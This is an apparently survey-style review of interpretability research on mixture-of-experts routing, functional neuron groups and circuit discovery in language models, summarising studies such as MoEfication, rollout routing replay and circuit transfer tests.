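Under random routing, two selections of k experts from a pool of N share k²/N experts on average. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts, so the expected overlap is 0.25. If the selections for two sentences share six experts, the score is (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.74.

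All six models tested, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, had higher scores when the sense was the same. Replacing a word gave a similar result. For example, in "My last show was glorious", the synonym "splendid" should keep more of the original experts than "notable" would. The differences were statistically significant in every model and largest in the middle layers.

They were also small. Averaged over layers, the gap between same and different senses was at most about 0.06, which in DeepSeek-R1 is less than half an expert out of eight. The test may underestimate the effect of context, because each prompt asked for a definition and then began the answer with the same stock phrase before repeating the word. Still, these results are consistent with both earlier findings. The meaning of a word in context affects routing, but the word itself and the wording around it seem to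 account for much more.

### Between the question and the answer

If subject matter determined routing, two solutions to the same mathematics problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. In each model, they compared pairs of solutions by their most-used experts, meaning the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections.

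Routing overlapped by about 60% between solutions to the same problem by different writers, and by about as much between solutions to different problems by the same writer. The overlap was clearly higher only for repeated solutions to the same problem by the same writer. The writer's habits, such as notation and phrasing, thus seem to affect routing about as much as the problem does.

The 60% is hard to interpret without a chance level. If 40 of 64 experts were needed to reach 80%, two random sets of 40 would share 25 on average, an overlap of 45%.

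Routing can also change when a model moves from reading a prompt to writing its answer. In one test, Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, received pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain language and explaining the same concept in mathematical language. It used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. While it wrote the answers, its routing stayed very similar for some pairs and differed sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

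In an extreme case, the deepest layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. To test whether the other experts mattered, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those the model used most often on one handwritten paragraph. The prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially on the answers, so the removed experts were needed there.

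They suggest that the last layers are already preparing the opening of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, which is similar for every prompt. In support of this, the effect weakened when they removed the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message. ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model, did not show a comparable collapse.

These results are a further reason for caution about the standing committees, which were identified at the end of short exam prompts. A committee identified there may not be the one the model uses when it writes its answer. However, none of the three models in that study is gpt-oss-20b, so the same collapse may not occur in them.

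### Routing during training

Routing can also change during training. The same token in the same text can go to different experts at different times because the router and the hidden states are both changing. In *StableMoE* (2022), Dai and colleagues called this routing fluctuation. An expert may learn early in training from a token that the finished model sends to a different expert. To address this, they first have the model learn a routing strategy, then freeze the router and continue training.

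Routers may settle early even when they are not frozen, which Muennighoff and colleagues call router saturation. After 1% of training, up to 60% of OLMoE's expert choices already match the final ones, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. At least 40% of the choices still change later.

Routing also causes practical problems in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine, then use a separate training engine to recalculate their probabilities and update the model. Both engines use the same parameters but add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can change which experts the router selects when their scores are nearly tied.

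Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often two engines route the same text differently. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and ran the same texts through the other. Although the parameters and text were identical, about 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A decision counts as different if even one of its eight experts changes, so the share of experts that changed is probably much lower.

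Ma and colleagues proposed recording which experts the inference engine selects and making the training engine use the same ones, a method called rollout routing replay. The training engine still calculates the routing weights itself, so the router can keep learning. Replay halved the discrepancy between the two engines' predictions, from 0.0015 to 0.00075 in KL divergence, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model. This suggests that differences in expert selection caused most of the discrepancy beyond the dense model's level. The researchers also report that replay prevented training from collapsing and slowed it by only 3.45%.

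Mismatches can come from changes in the router as well as from rounding. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that training often uses answers from a slightly older version of the model, so the router may have changed since. Replay can't remove every kind of mismatch. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes large-scale training software that includes replay as an option, but warns that replay may help little when generation and training run asynchronously.

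Replay also has a drawback. Suppose the older model selected experts 3 and 2 for a token, and the current router would select 3 and 1. Replay trains expert 2 on this token instead of expert 1. *PR2* (2026) notes that newly relevant experts can miss out on training in this way. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. These gradients improve the model as it would run with the old selection of experts, rather than with the selection the router would make now.

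## Do neurons form functional groups of their own?

Nothing in a dense network, or inside a single expert, shows which neurons belong together, so researchers have to choose a criterion, and their choice affects what they find. One method starts from a chosen function and looks for the weights that are enough to perform it. Two other methods start from activations. The first groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and repeats this for successive stretches of input, so neurons can change groups. The second splits a layer once, grouping neurons that are active on the same tokens. With both of these methods, researchers then have to test whether the groups do anything in particular.

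### A mask for each function

Csordás and colleagues search among weights and not among neurons, because two functions can share a neuron without sharing the weights that do the work. They find the weights for a function, such as addition, in four steps:

1. They train the network on the whole task and then freeze its weights.
2. They give each weight a number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight: 1 / (1 + exp(−lᵢ)). The probability starts at 0.9.
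3. They draw random masks from these probabilities, run the masked network on addition problems only, and adjust the numbers so that the answers improve. A penalty lowers the probability of every weight that addition doesn't need.
4. They keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

A mask can only keep or delete weights. If it could also rescale them, training the mask might teach the network something new. Even keeping and deleting weights can teach it something to some extent. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, note that masks can find well-performing sub-networks in a network with random weights. In their own experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so the masks did reflect what the networks had learned.

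Csordás and colleagues used masks to test whether different functions use different weights. Their network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle layers.

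The overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which alone limits the Jaccard overlap to at most 26%. The networks' errors are more informative. When a feed-forward network kept only its addition weights and was given multiplication problems, it tended to add the numbers. A recurrent network tended to give invalid outputs instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

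The networks that computed a + b and c + d used mostly different weights, even though both sums need the same function. A network that computes both sums at once can't use a single adder for both, so the researchers also gave a recurrent network the two pairs one after the other. It still didn't use the same adder for both.

Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Addition and multiplication had the same inputs and outputs, and shared weights near them. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, and shared few weights anywhere. To reuse one adder, a network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place and then send each result to its own output. Ordinary weights have to do this routing and the arithmetic at the same time, which the researchers think is hard to learn.

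Transformers avoid part of this problem because they apply the same MLP to every token. An addition problem at the start of a text and one at the end pass through the same weights, although the model can still use different neurons or layers for each.

### How separate do two parts have to be?

Béna and Goodman built networks that were already divided into two halves and tested whether the halves would take on separate functions. Each half had 100 neurons, all connected to one another. In each direction between the halves, a fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections were present.

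Each half saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd, both were even, or there was one of each. Each half therefore needed to send the other only one bit of information, whether its digit was odd or even.

A standard measure of structural separation is modularity, or Q:

Q = share of connections inside groups − share expected if the connections were random

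The random case keeps each neuron's number of connections the same. With p = 1%, 20,000 connections are within the halves and 200 run between them. About 99% of connections are therefore within a half, compared with 50% in the random case, so Q is 0.49. With two equal groups, Q can't exceed 0.5.

The researchers measured functional specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout on each half to see which digit it could name. They trained masks that kept 5% of the weights for naming one digit, and counted how many of these weights lay in each half. Finally, they changed one digit at a time and measured how much each half's activations changed. Each result became a score:

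specialisation = (own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

For example, if a half contains 90% of the weights for its own digit and 10% of those for the other digit, the score is 0.8.

| Possible connections in use (p) | Connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 1,800 | 0.35 | little or none |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 | starts to rise substantially on the mask measure |
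| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | starts to rise on the other two measures |
| 0.01% | 1 | almost 0.50 | high on all three measures |

A hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, so neither half had to recognise its digit alone. The networks were small and the task was artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that clusters of connections aren't always functional modules. A researcher who finds a Q of 0.35 in a trained network still has to test what the clusters do.

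### Groups that change over time

Researchers can also calculate Q from activity, by treating the correlation between two neurons' activity as the strength of their connection. If they do this separately for successive stretches of input, called windows, a neuron can belong to different groups at different times. Neuroscientists use this method on brain scans. *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (Gu, Mattar and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an artificial network with 120 hidden neurons.

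The network was Hebbian, meaning that some of its connections change with its own activity, even after training. At each step it received a list of 100 numbers and had to report whether the list matched the one from five steps earlier. After each list, it weakened the connections from that list's inputs to the neurons that had responded. If the same list came back, it produced a weaker response, which the network could use as a sign of familiarity.

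Gu and colleagues trained 120 copies of this network. At regular points in training, they ran each copy on 2,500 test lists, divided into 50 windows of 50 lists, and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in every window. An algorithm then looked for the grouping with the highest Q. For every pair of neurons i and j that are in the same group in window l, Q increases by

rᵢⱼₗ − γ · kᵢₗkⱼₗ / 2mₗ

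Here r is the correlation between the two neurons, k is the sum of a neuron's correlations in that window, and 2m is the sum of k over all neurons. The subtracted term is the correlation expected by chance, and a larger γ produces smaller groups. Q also includes a bonus C for each neuron that stays in the same group from one window to another. The total is then scaled to make its maximum comparable across networks.

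The researchers defined a neuron's flexibility as the share of transitions between consecutive windows in which it switches groups. Fifty windows have 49 transitions, so a neuron that switches seven times has a flexibility of about 14%.

Over training, the networks formed fewer groups with a higher Q, and both flexibility and accuracy rose. This does not show that flexibility makes a network more accurate, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Late in training, the more accurate copies tended to have lower Q and more stable groups than the less accurate ones.

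Flexibility also depends on the settings. With C at zero, the algorithm groups each window separately, while a large C forces the same grouping on all of them. Chance also affects flexibility, because over 50 lists even two unrelated neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. Correlations between hidden neurons became weaker during training, so chance probably influenced the later groupings more, which alone could make neurons appear to switch groups more often. One way to check would be to shuffle the lists between windows and repeat the analysis.

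The task was the same in every window, and Gu and colleagues did not switch any groups off. Their result is therefore evidence that correlation patterns changed, but not that neurons took on new functions.

### Neurons that are active together

The T5 language models use only a few percent of their neurons for a typical token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tested whether these neurons fall into fixed groups, so that a dense layer could work like a mixture of experts. T5-Large has 4,096 neurons in each MLP, which they split into 128 groups of 32. For every pair of neurons, they computed

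co-activation = Σ (activation of neuron 1 × activation of neuron 2),

where the sum runs over the tokens on which both are active. An algorithm then split the layer so that pairs with high co-activation ended up in the same group wherever possible. For each token, a small trained network predicted the total activation of every group, and only the groups with the highest predictions ran. The original parameters did not change.

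The models kept more than 95% of their original performance when they used 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. With 25% of these parameters, they ran twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

The result suggests that active neurons are concentrated in certain groups. If 5% of the neurons were active and spread at random, about four fifths of groups of 32 would contain at least one (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). However, the model may not need every active neuron. The groups also came from models fine-tuned for one task, on text from that task, so good performance on movie reviews doesn't show that the same groups would work for reading comprehension.

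In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether such groups have functions. They compared groups in T5 with the built-in experts of a Switch Transformer, using 576 small classification problems. Each required distinguishing two senses of a word, recognising whether a fact was correct, or performing a language task such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each problem, they identified the 1% of neurons whose activations best predicted the answer. A group counted as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance. The table gives the share of groups that passed this test.

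| Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35% | 26% | 22% |

A quarter of the random control groups passed on word senses, probably because the same neurons are useful for many of the word pairs and any group that happens to contain a few of them will pass. The difference between real and random groups is much clearer for facts and tasks.

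The researchers then added noise to the 10% of groups in T5's last four layers that best predicted answers, which reduced accuracy on language tasks to about the level of guessing. At levels above 6%, adding noise to whole groups reduced accuracy more than adding it to the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that neurons within a group work together.

The evidence from the Switch Transformer is weaker. Its average score was 73.2 with all experts available, 72.8 without the functional experts, and 74.5 with only the functional ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model after each restriction, so the remaining experts could have learned to replace the missing ones.

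### From ReLU to current models

MoEfication exploits what is usually called contextual sparsity, meaning that each input needs only some of the neurons, and which ones depends on the input. It was designed for ReLU models, where skipping inactive neurons doesn't change the result. The mixture-of-experts models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues) use the smooth activation function SiLU, so skipping a neuron usually changes the result slightly.

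Mixture-of-experts models already select experts for each token, but Zhou and colleagues found that many neurons inside the experts are also dispensable. They removed a quarter of the neurons from six models, choosing which neurons to remove by their importance on eleven kinds of text. The models kept between 91% and 98% of their original performance on average. When they removed half the neurons, the models kept between 61% and 88%.

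This is pruning rather than contextual sparsity, because the same neurons are missing for every input. But which neurons the model can lose still depends on what it is used for. The intact Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 88% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test. After losing half its neurons in this way, it solved only 4%. When the researchers chose the neurons using only the five kinds of text that call for free-form answers, it solved 67%.

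The practical gains also differ from those of MoEfication. Removing half the neurons reduced the models' memory use by 36% to 43%. It made them 17% to 39% faster at processing prompts but hardly any faster at generating answers.

### Different neurons for different subjects

Zhou and colleagues also used neuron importance to look for groups. They define a neuron's importance on a kind of text as

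importance = √( Σ (routing weight × activation)² ) × length of the neuron's writing list,

where the sum runs over all tokens. Tokens that the router doesn't send to the neuron's expert add nothing. Suppose a neuron's writing list has length 2 and the neuron processes two tokens. If its routing weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and its activations are 6 and 10, the products are 3 and 4. The square root of 9 + 16 is 5, so its importance is 10. The measure resembles the one Herbst and colleagues used for whole experts, but it can show differences between neurons in the same expert.

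The researchers used nine kinds of text. Eight covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as multiple-choice questions and as text for free-form answers. The ninth was code. They divided each kind into two halves of 64 documents and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer, which in OLMoE is 4,096 of 65,536. The table shows the share of one set's neurons that also appear in another set.

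| Model | Same kind of text | Different kinds of text | Different kinds, if only routing differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 58% | 15% | 49% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 40% |

Random sets would share 6.25% of their members. The Jaccard overlap is 41% to 59% between sets for the same kind of text and 8% to 13% between sets for different kinds.

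The last column tests whether routing alone could explain these differences. A routing weight multiplies all neurons in an expert by the same number. If subjects differed only in routing, the neurons within each expert would keep the same order of importance on every kind of text, and two subjects would share between 29% and 49% of their neurons. They shared fewer, so different subjects seem to use different neurons even inside the same expert.

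Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this. When the researchers counted only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every set of documents, the overlap between different kinds of text rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), but the overlap within the same kind of text was still 37 to 43 percentage points higher. A model can therefore use different neurons for the same token depending on whether it appears in a medical text or a program.

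### Subject or format?

A text's format affects which neurons are in its set, as does its subject. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject, using four sizes of neuron set. On average, the two formats shared 35% of their neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 67% for multiple-choice text and 61% for free-form text. Texts on different subjects in the same format shared fewer, about 21% for multiple-choice questions and 15% for free-form text. Subject therefore has more influence than format, but changing the format still replaces most of the set.

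For the 58% to 74% figures in the table, both halves of each kind of text come from the same datasets, so they share question styles and typical wording as well as a subject. The 35% overlap across formats is probably a better guide to how many neurons belong to a subject regardless of how the text is written. That comparison is also imperfect, because the two formats come from different datasets and the multiple-choice mathematics includes science questions.

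In three models, the effect of switching neurons off also depended on whether they were important for free-form or multiple-choice text. Qwen3.5 correctly answered 84% of the questions in C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. Its score fell to 77% without its most important neurons for free-form Chinese, and to 37% without those for multiple-choice Chinese. In the older Qwen3, switching off either set reduced the score to about the level of guessing.

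### Groups that cross expert boundaries

A subject's neurons are neither confined to a few experts nor spread evenly. Across the six models, the tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held between 42% and 74% of a subject's set. To find out whether each subject has its own experts, Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons selected for only one of the nine kinds of text, and calculated

enrichment = subject's share of these neurons in one expert / subject's share of these neurons in the whole layer.

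If code accounts for 10% of the exclusive neurons in the layer and 30% of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for code is 3. For each kind of text, 13% to 23% of experts were significantly enriched, and those experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons exclusive to that text. Across the nine kinds of text, the average expert was therefore enriched for one or two. The router also sent enriched experts a larger share of tokens from the text they were enriched for than from other text.

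An expert can therefore contain one cluster of neurons for code and another for medicine, and receive extra tokens from both. This could explain why experts look specialised in some studies and mixed in others. But the clusters overlap, as between 60% and 72% of the neurons in a subject's set also belonged to the set for at least one other kind of text.

The ablations show that the models depend on these neurons. When the researchers switched off the top 10% of neurons for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. Switching off a set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on GSM8K to about 1% or less. Switching off a random 10% of neurons never lowered a model's score on any test by more than 16 percentage points.

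However, each ablated model was tested only on tasks that matched the set of neurons removed. If many of the code neurons are also used for mathematics, removing them could have damaged performance on both. Csordás and colleagues tested each mask on both the matching operation and the other one. The same comparison here would show how specific the groups are.

### Which boundaries last?

Groups could also change during training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that the ranking of groups by how well they predicted answers settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took until about 75%. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison using importance, adding up the importance of an expert's neurons to get the expert's importance. They measured how well rankings from successive saved versions of a model agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order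 and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Experts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, successive versions in pre-training | 0.990 | 0.939 |
| OpenMoE, successive versions in pre-training | 0.916 | 0.842 |
| OLMoE, first to last version in pre-training | 0.433 | 0.337 |
| OpenMoE, first to last version in pre-training | 0.526 | 0.450 |

Experts were steadier than neurons in all four comparisons, but this doesn't necessarily mean that experts are natural units. If some of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert gain importance while others lose it, the changes partly cancel out in the expert's total, so a random group of 1,024 neurons might be just as steady.

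The 2023 study did include random groups, which settled later than the experts in the Switch Transformer and the MoEfication groups in T5. Averaging alone therefore can't explain the stability that Zhang and colleagues found. They used a different measure, though, so it is still uncertain how much averaging contributes to the results for OLMoE and OpenMoE.

The advantage of experts is also small over long periods. Although the boundaries of experts are fixed, their importance rankings changed almost as much as those of neurons between the first and last versions. In OpenMoE, the ranking of experts by number of tokens received changed even more, with an agreement of only 0.19.

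The neurons that served each subject changed as OLMoE trained, but the degree of separation between subjects changed much less. After 20 billion tokens, two samples of the same kind of text already shared 71% of their most important neurons, compared with 21% for samples of different kinds. At the end of training, the figures were 74% and 24%.

Most of this reorganisation was over by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions from example answers. The largest change after pre-training came in this step. Agreement between neuron rankings before and after it was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open mixture-of-experts family. In later steps, agreement was above 0.99.

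A list of the neurons for mathematics could therefore remain useful through the last stages of training, but one made early in pre-training would probably be out of date. In a finished model, such a list is repeatable when it covers thousands of neurons and is based on dozens of documents with the same subject and format. A neuron's importance is the sum of its contributions over all those documents, so it can rank high for mathematics because of a few problems and contribute almost nothing to the rest. Finding the neurons that matter for a single problem requires tracing the circuit for that problem.

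## Does a network use the same circuit each time it does a task?

A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. If a network used the same circuit each time it did a task, that circuit would be a good candidate for a component that lasts from input to input. Researchers can trace a circuit for a single sentence or for hundreds of sentences that pose the same kind of problem. The circuits they find for one task differ, sometimes greatly, even though researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. Some of the differences reflect real changes in how the network solves the problem, while others come from the search method.

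### Swapping activations between two sentences

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. To find the parts of the network that pick the right name, they need a nearly identical sentence with a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the answer.

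The parts are usually MLPs and attention heads. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier tokens and adds its own output to the hidden state. A method called activation patching tests one part at a time with three runs:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and save every part's output.
2. Do the same with the changed sentence.
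3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one part's output with its output from the changed sentence.

The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw number the network converts into a word's probability. Suppose the score is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the changed one. If swapping one head's output lowers the score from 3 to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between them, or a third. The reverse swap, from the original sentence into the changed one, tests whether restoring this head alone moves the answer back towards "Mary".

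Testing every part this way takes one run per part, and Qwen3-4B has 1,188 heads and MLPs and about 350,000 neurons. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects instead:

estimated effect = change in activation × slope of the score

If a neuron's activation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the score rises by 5 for each unit of activation (a slope of 5), the estimated change in score is −3. A few runs give the slopes for all parts. But the slope can change between the two activations, so EAP-IG averages it over several points in between. Another method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves out of the circuit those whose removal barely changes the predictions.

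Researchers then check the circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from the changed sentence. They calculate

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty score) / (full network's score − empty score),

where the empty score is the one that remains when the circuit is replaced as well. If the full network scores 3, the empty one −3 and the circuit 2.4, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

### The same large parts, but different neurons

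A faithful circuit may still vary from example to example, or serve every task equally. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions. They defined an example's circuit as the 10% of the model's parts that were most important for that example, and a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

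Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. If accuracy on addition falls 50 percentage points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 40 when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 10 points. The table gives results for EAP-IG and for RelP, which replaces the slope with a different measure of influence.

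| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Jaccard overlap between the two methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent within a task but barely specific to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP, just as different subjects use different neurons within one expert. One of the three heads mostly attended to the start of the text. Sharing such parts does not show that the network solves two tasks in the same way.

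Neuron circuits are specific, but they vary greatly between examples. Neuron reuse stayed far below that of larger parts at every circuit size from 1% to 30%, so the variation is not just an effect of the 10% cut-off. Still, in a model with 229,376 neurons, each example's circuit has about 22,900, so 3.9% reuse is roughly 900 neurons. If each example's neurons were a random 10%, practically none would recur in half of the examples.

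Removing these recurring neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, by a wider margin than in the equivalent test on heads and MLPs. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani mainly removed neurons by setting their activations to zero, which can give misleading results, but their conclusions held when they used average activations instead. Most tasks thus seem to have a small, stable core of neurons alongside many that change with the example.

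In the last row of the table, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is a reason for caution about all such results. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Families of prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence to study how circuits vary. The method needs only one run of the model and no second sentence for comparison. It starts from the parts of the model that most directly favour the right name and works backwards to find why each head attends to a particular token.

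An attention head responds to certain directions in the hidden state. The method splits the hidden state into each earlier part's contribution along each of these directions. It then removes the most important contributions until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the head's signals, and tracing continues from the heads that produced them.

The researchers tested prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient, Justin, is named first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient, Kelly, is named second. Grouped by similarity, GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded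 to the wording.

In GPT-2, an important attention head in layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the output whether the recipient comes first or second, but different signals guide it to the name in each case. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head adds a matching signal at the word "to", and the match draws the layer-9 head's attention to the name. This can't work when the recipient comes first, and the head instead relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

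Translation has a similar effect. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by sentence structure and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in all four languages, but some of the signals those heads received were specific to one language, so a list of the heads alone would not show this difference.

The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote and checked them. By the researchers' own test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B were interpretable. The method also stops at MLPs, so it doesn't show what caused an MLP's output. The clusters alone don't show whether a circuit for one name order would also work for the other.

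### Trying a circuit on another version of the task

A transfer test measures how faithful a circuit found on one kind of input is on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter but not the task itself. For example, an indirect-object sentence might have three people instead of two. The other tasks were addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then answers a question about one box.

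They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful on that variant than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise.

| Task | Both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
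| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Four of them come from the indirect-object task, which had only 21 pairs. This concentration fits with the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found. In sequence completion, transfer succeeded every time.

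The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One variant's mechanism may contain everything the other needs, or the two may be distinct but overlap. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, the count treats any shortfall above the noise as a failure, however small. The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

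A circuit that is faithful on a whole dataset can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of addition problems and entity-binding questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms.

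To avoid this, the researchers suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by transfer.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

Circuits can also differ when the mechanism stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a copying task made of meaningless word sequences. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target next.

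Every prompt followed the same rule, but the researchers varied how often the words occurred in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with three fresh sets of prompts for each, and tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running ACDC on every combination gave 75 circuits.

Most of the variation between these circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, circuits for different conditions had an average overlap of only 0.37, which made them look specialised, but two circuits for the same condition, found with fresh prompts, overlapped by only 0.39. The gap between the two figures was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

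The researchers then tested whether the connections found in only one condition served that condition in particular. They started with the core of connections common to all five conditions, added the connections unique to one, and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on its own condition.

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%, while random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Yet circuits for the other conditions worked without these connections, so the connections seem to be one of several ways to complete the same copying process.

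A larger core of connections, those found in at least three of the five conditions, was enough by itself. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity. Its graphs for different prompts shared a core of features but differed outside that core.

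### Would the test notice a real difference?

High transfer is informative only if the test can also show low transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to copy the token that had followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

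Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while switching off the MLPs in those layers impaired the memorised answers but not copying. The researchers therefore knew before they searched for circuits that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

The transfer test detected the difference. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (average transfer efficiency −0.056). Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. This control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, although a division between attention and MLPs is probably easier to detect than most differences in a large model.

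In another test on the copying task, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, where the hidden state may already contain the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model arrived at it.

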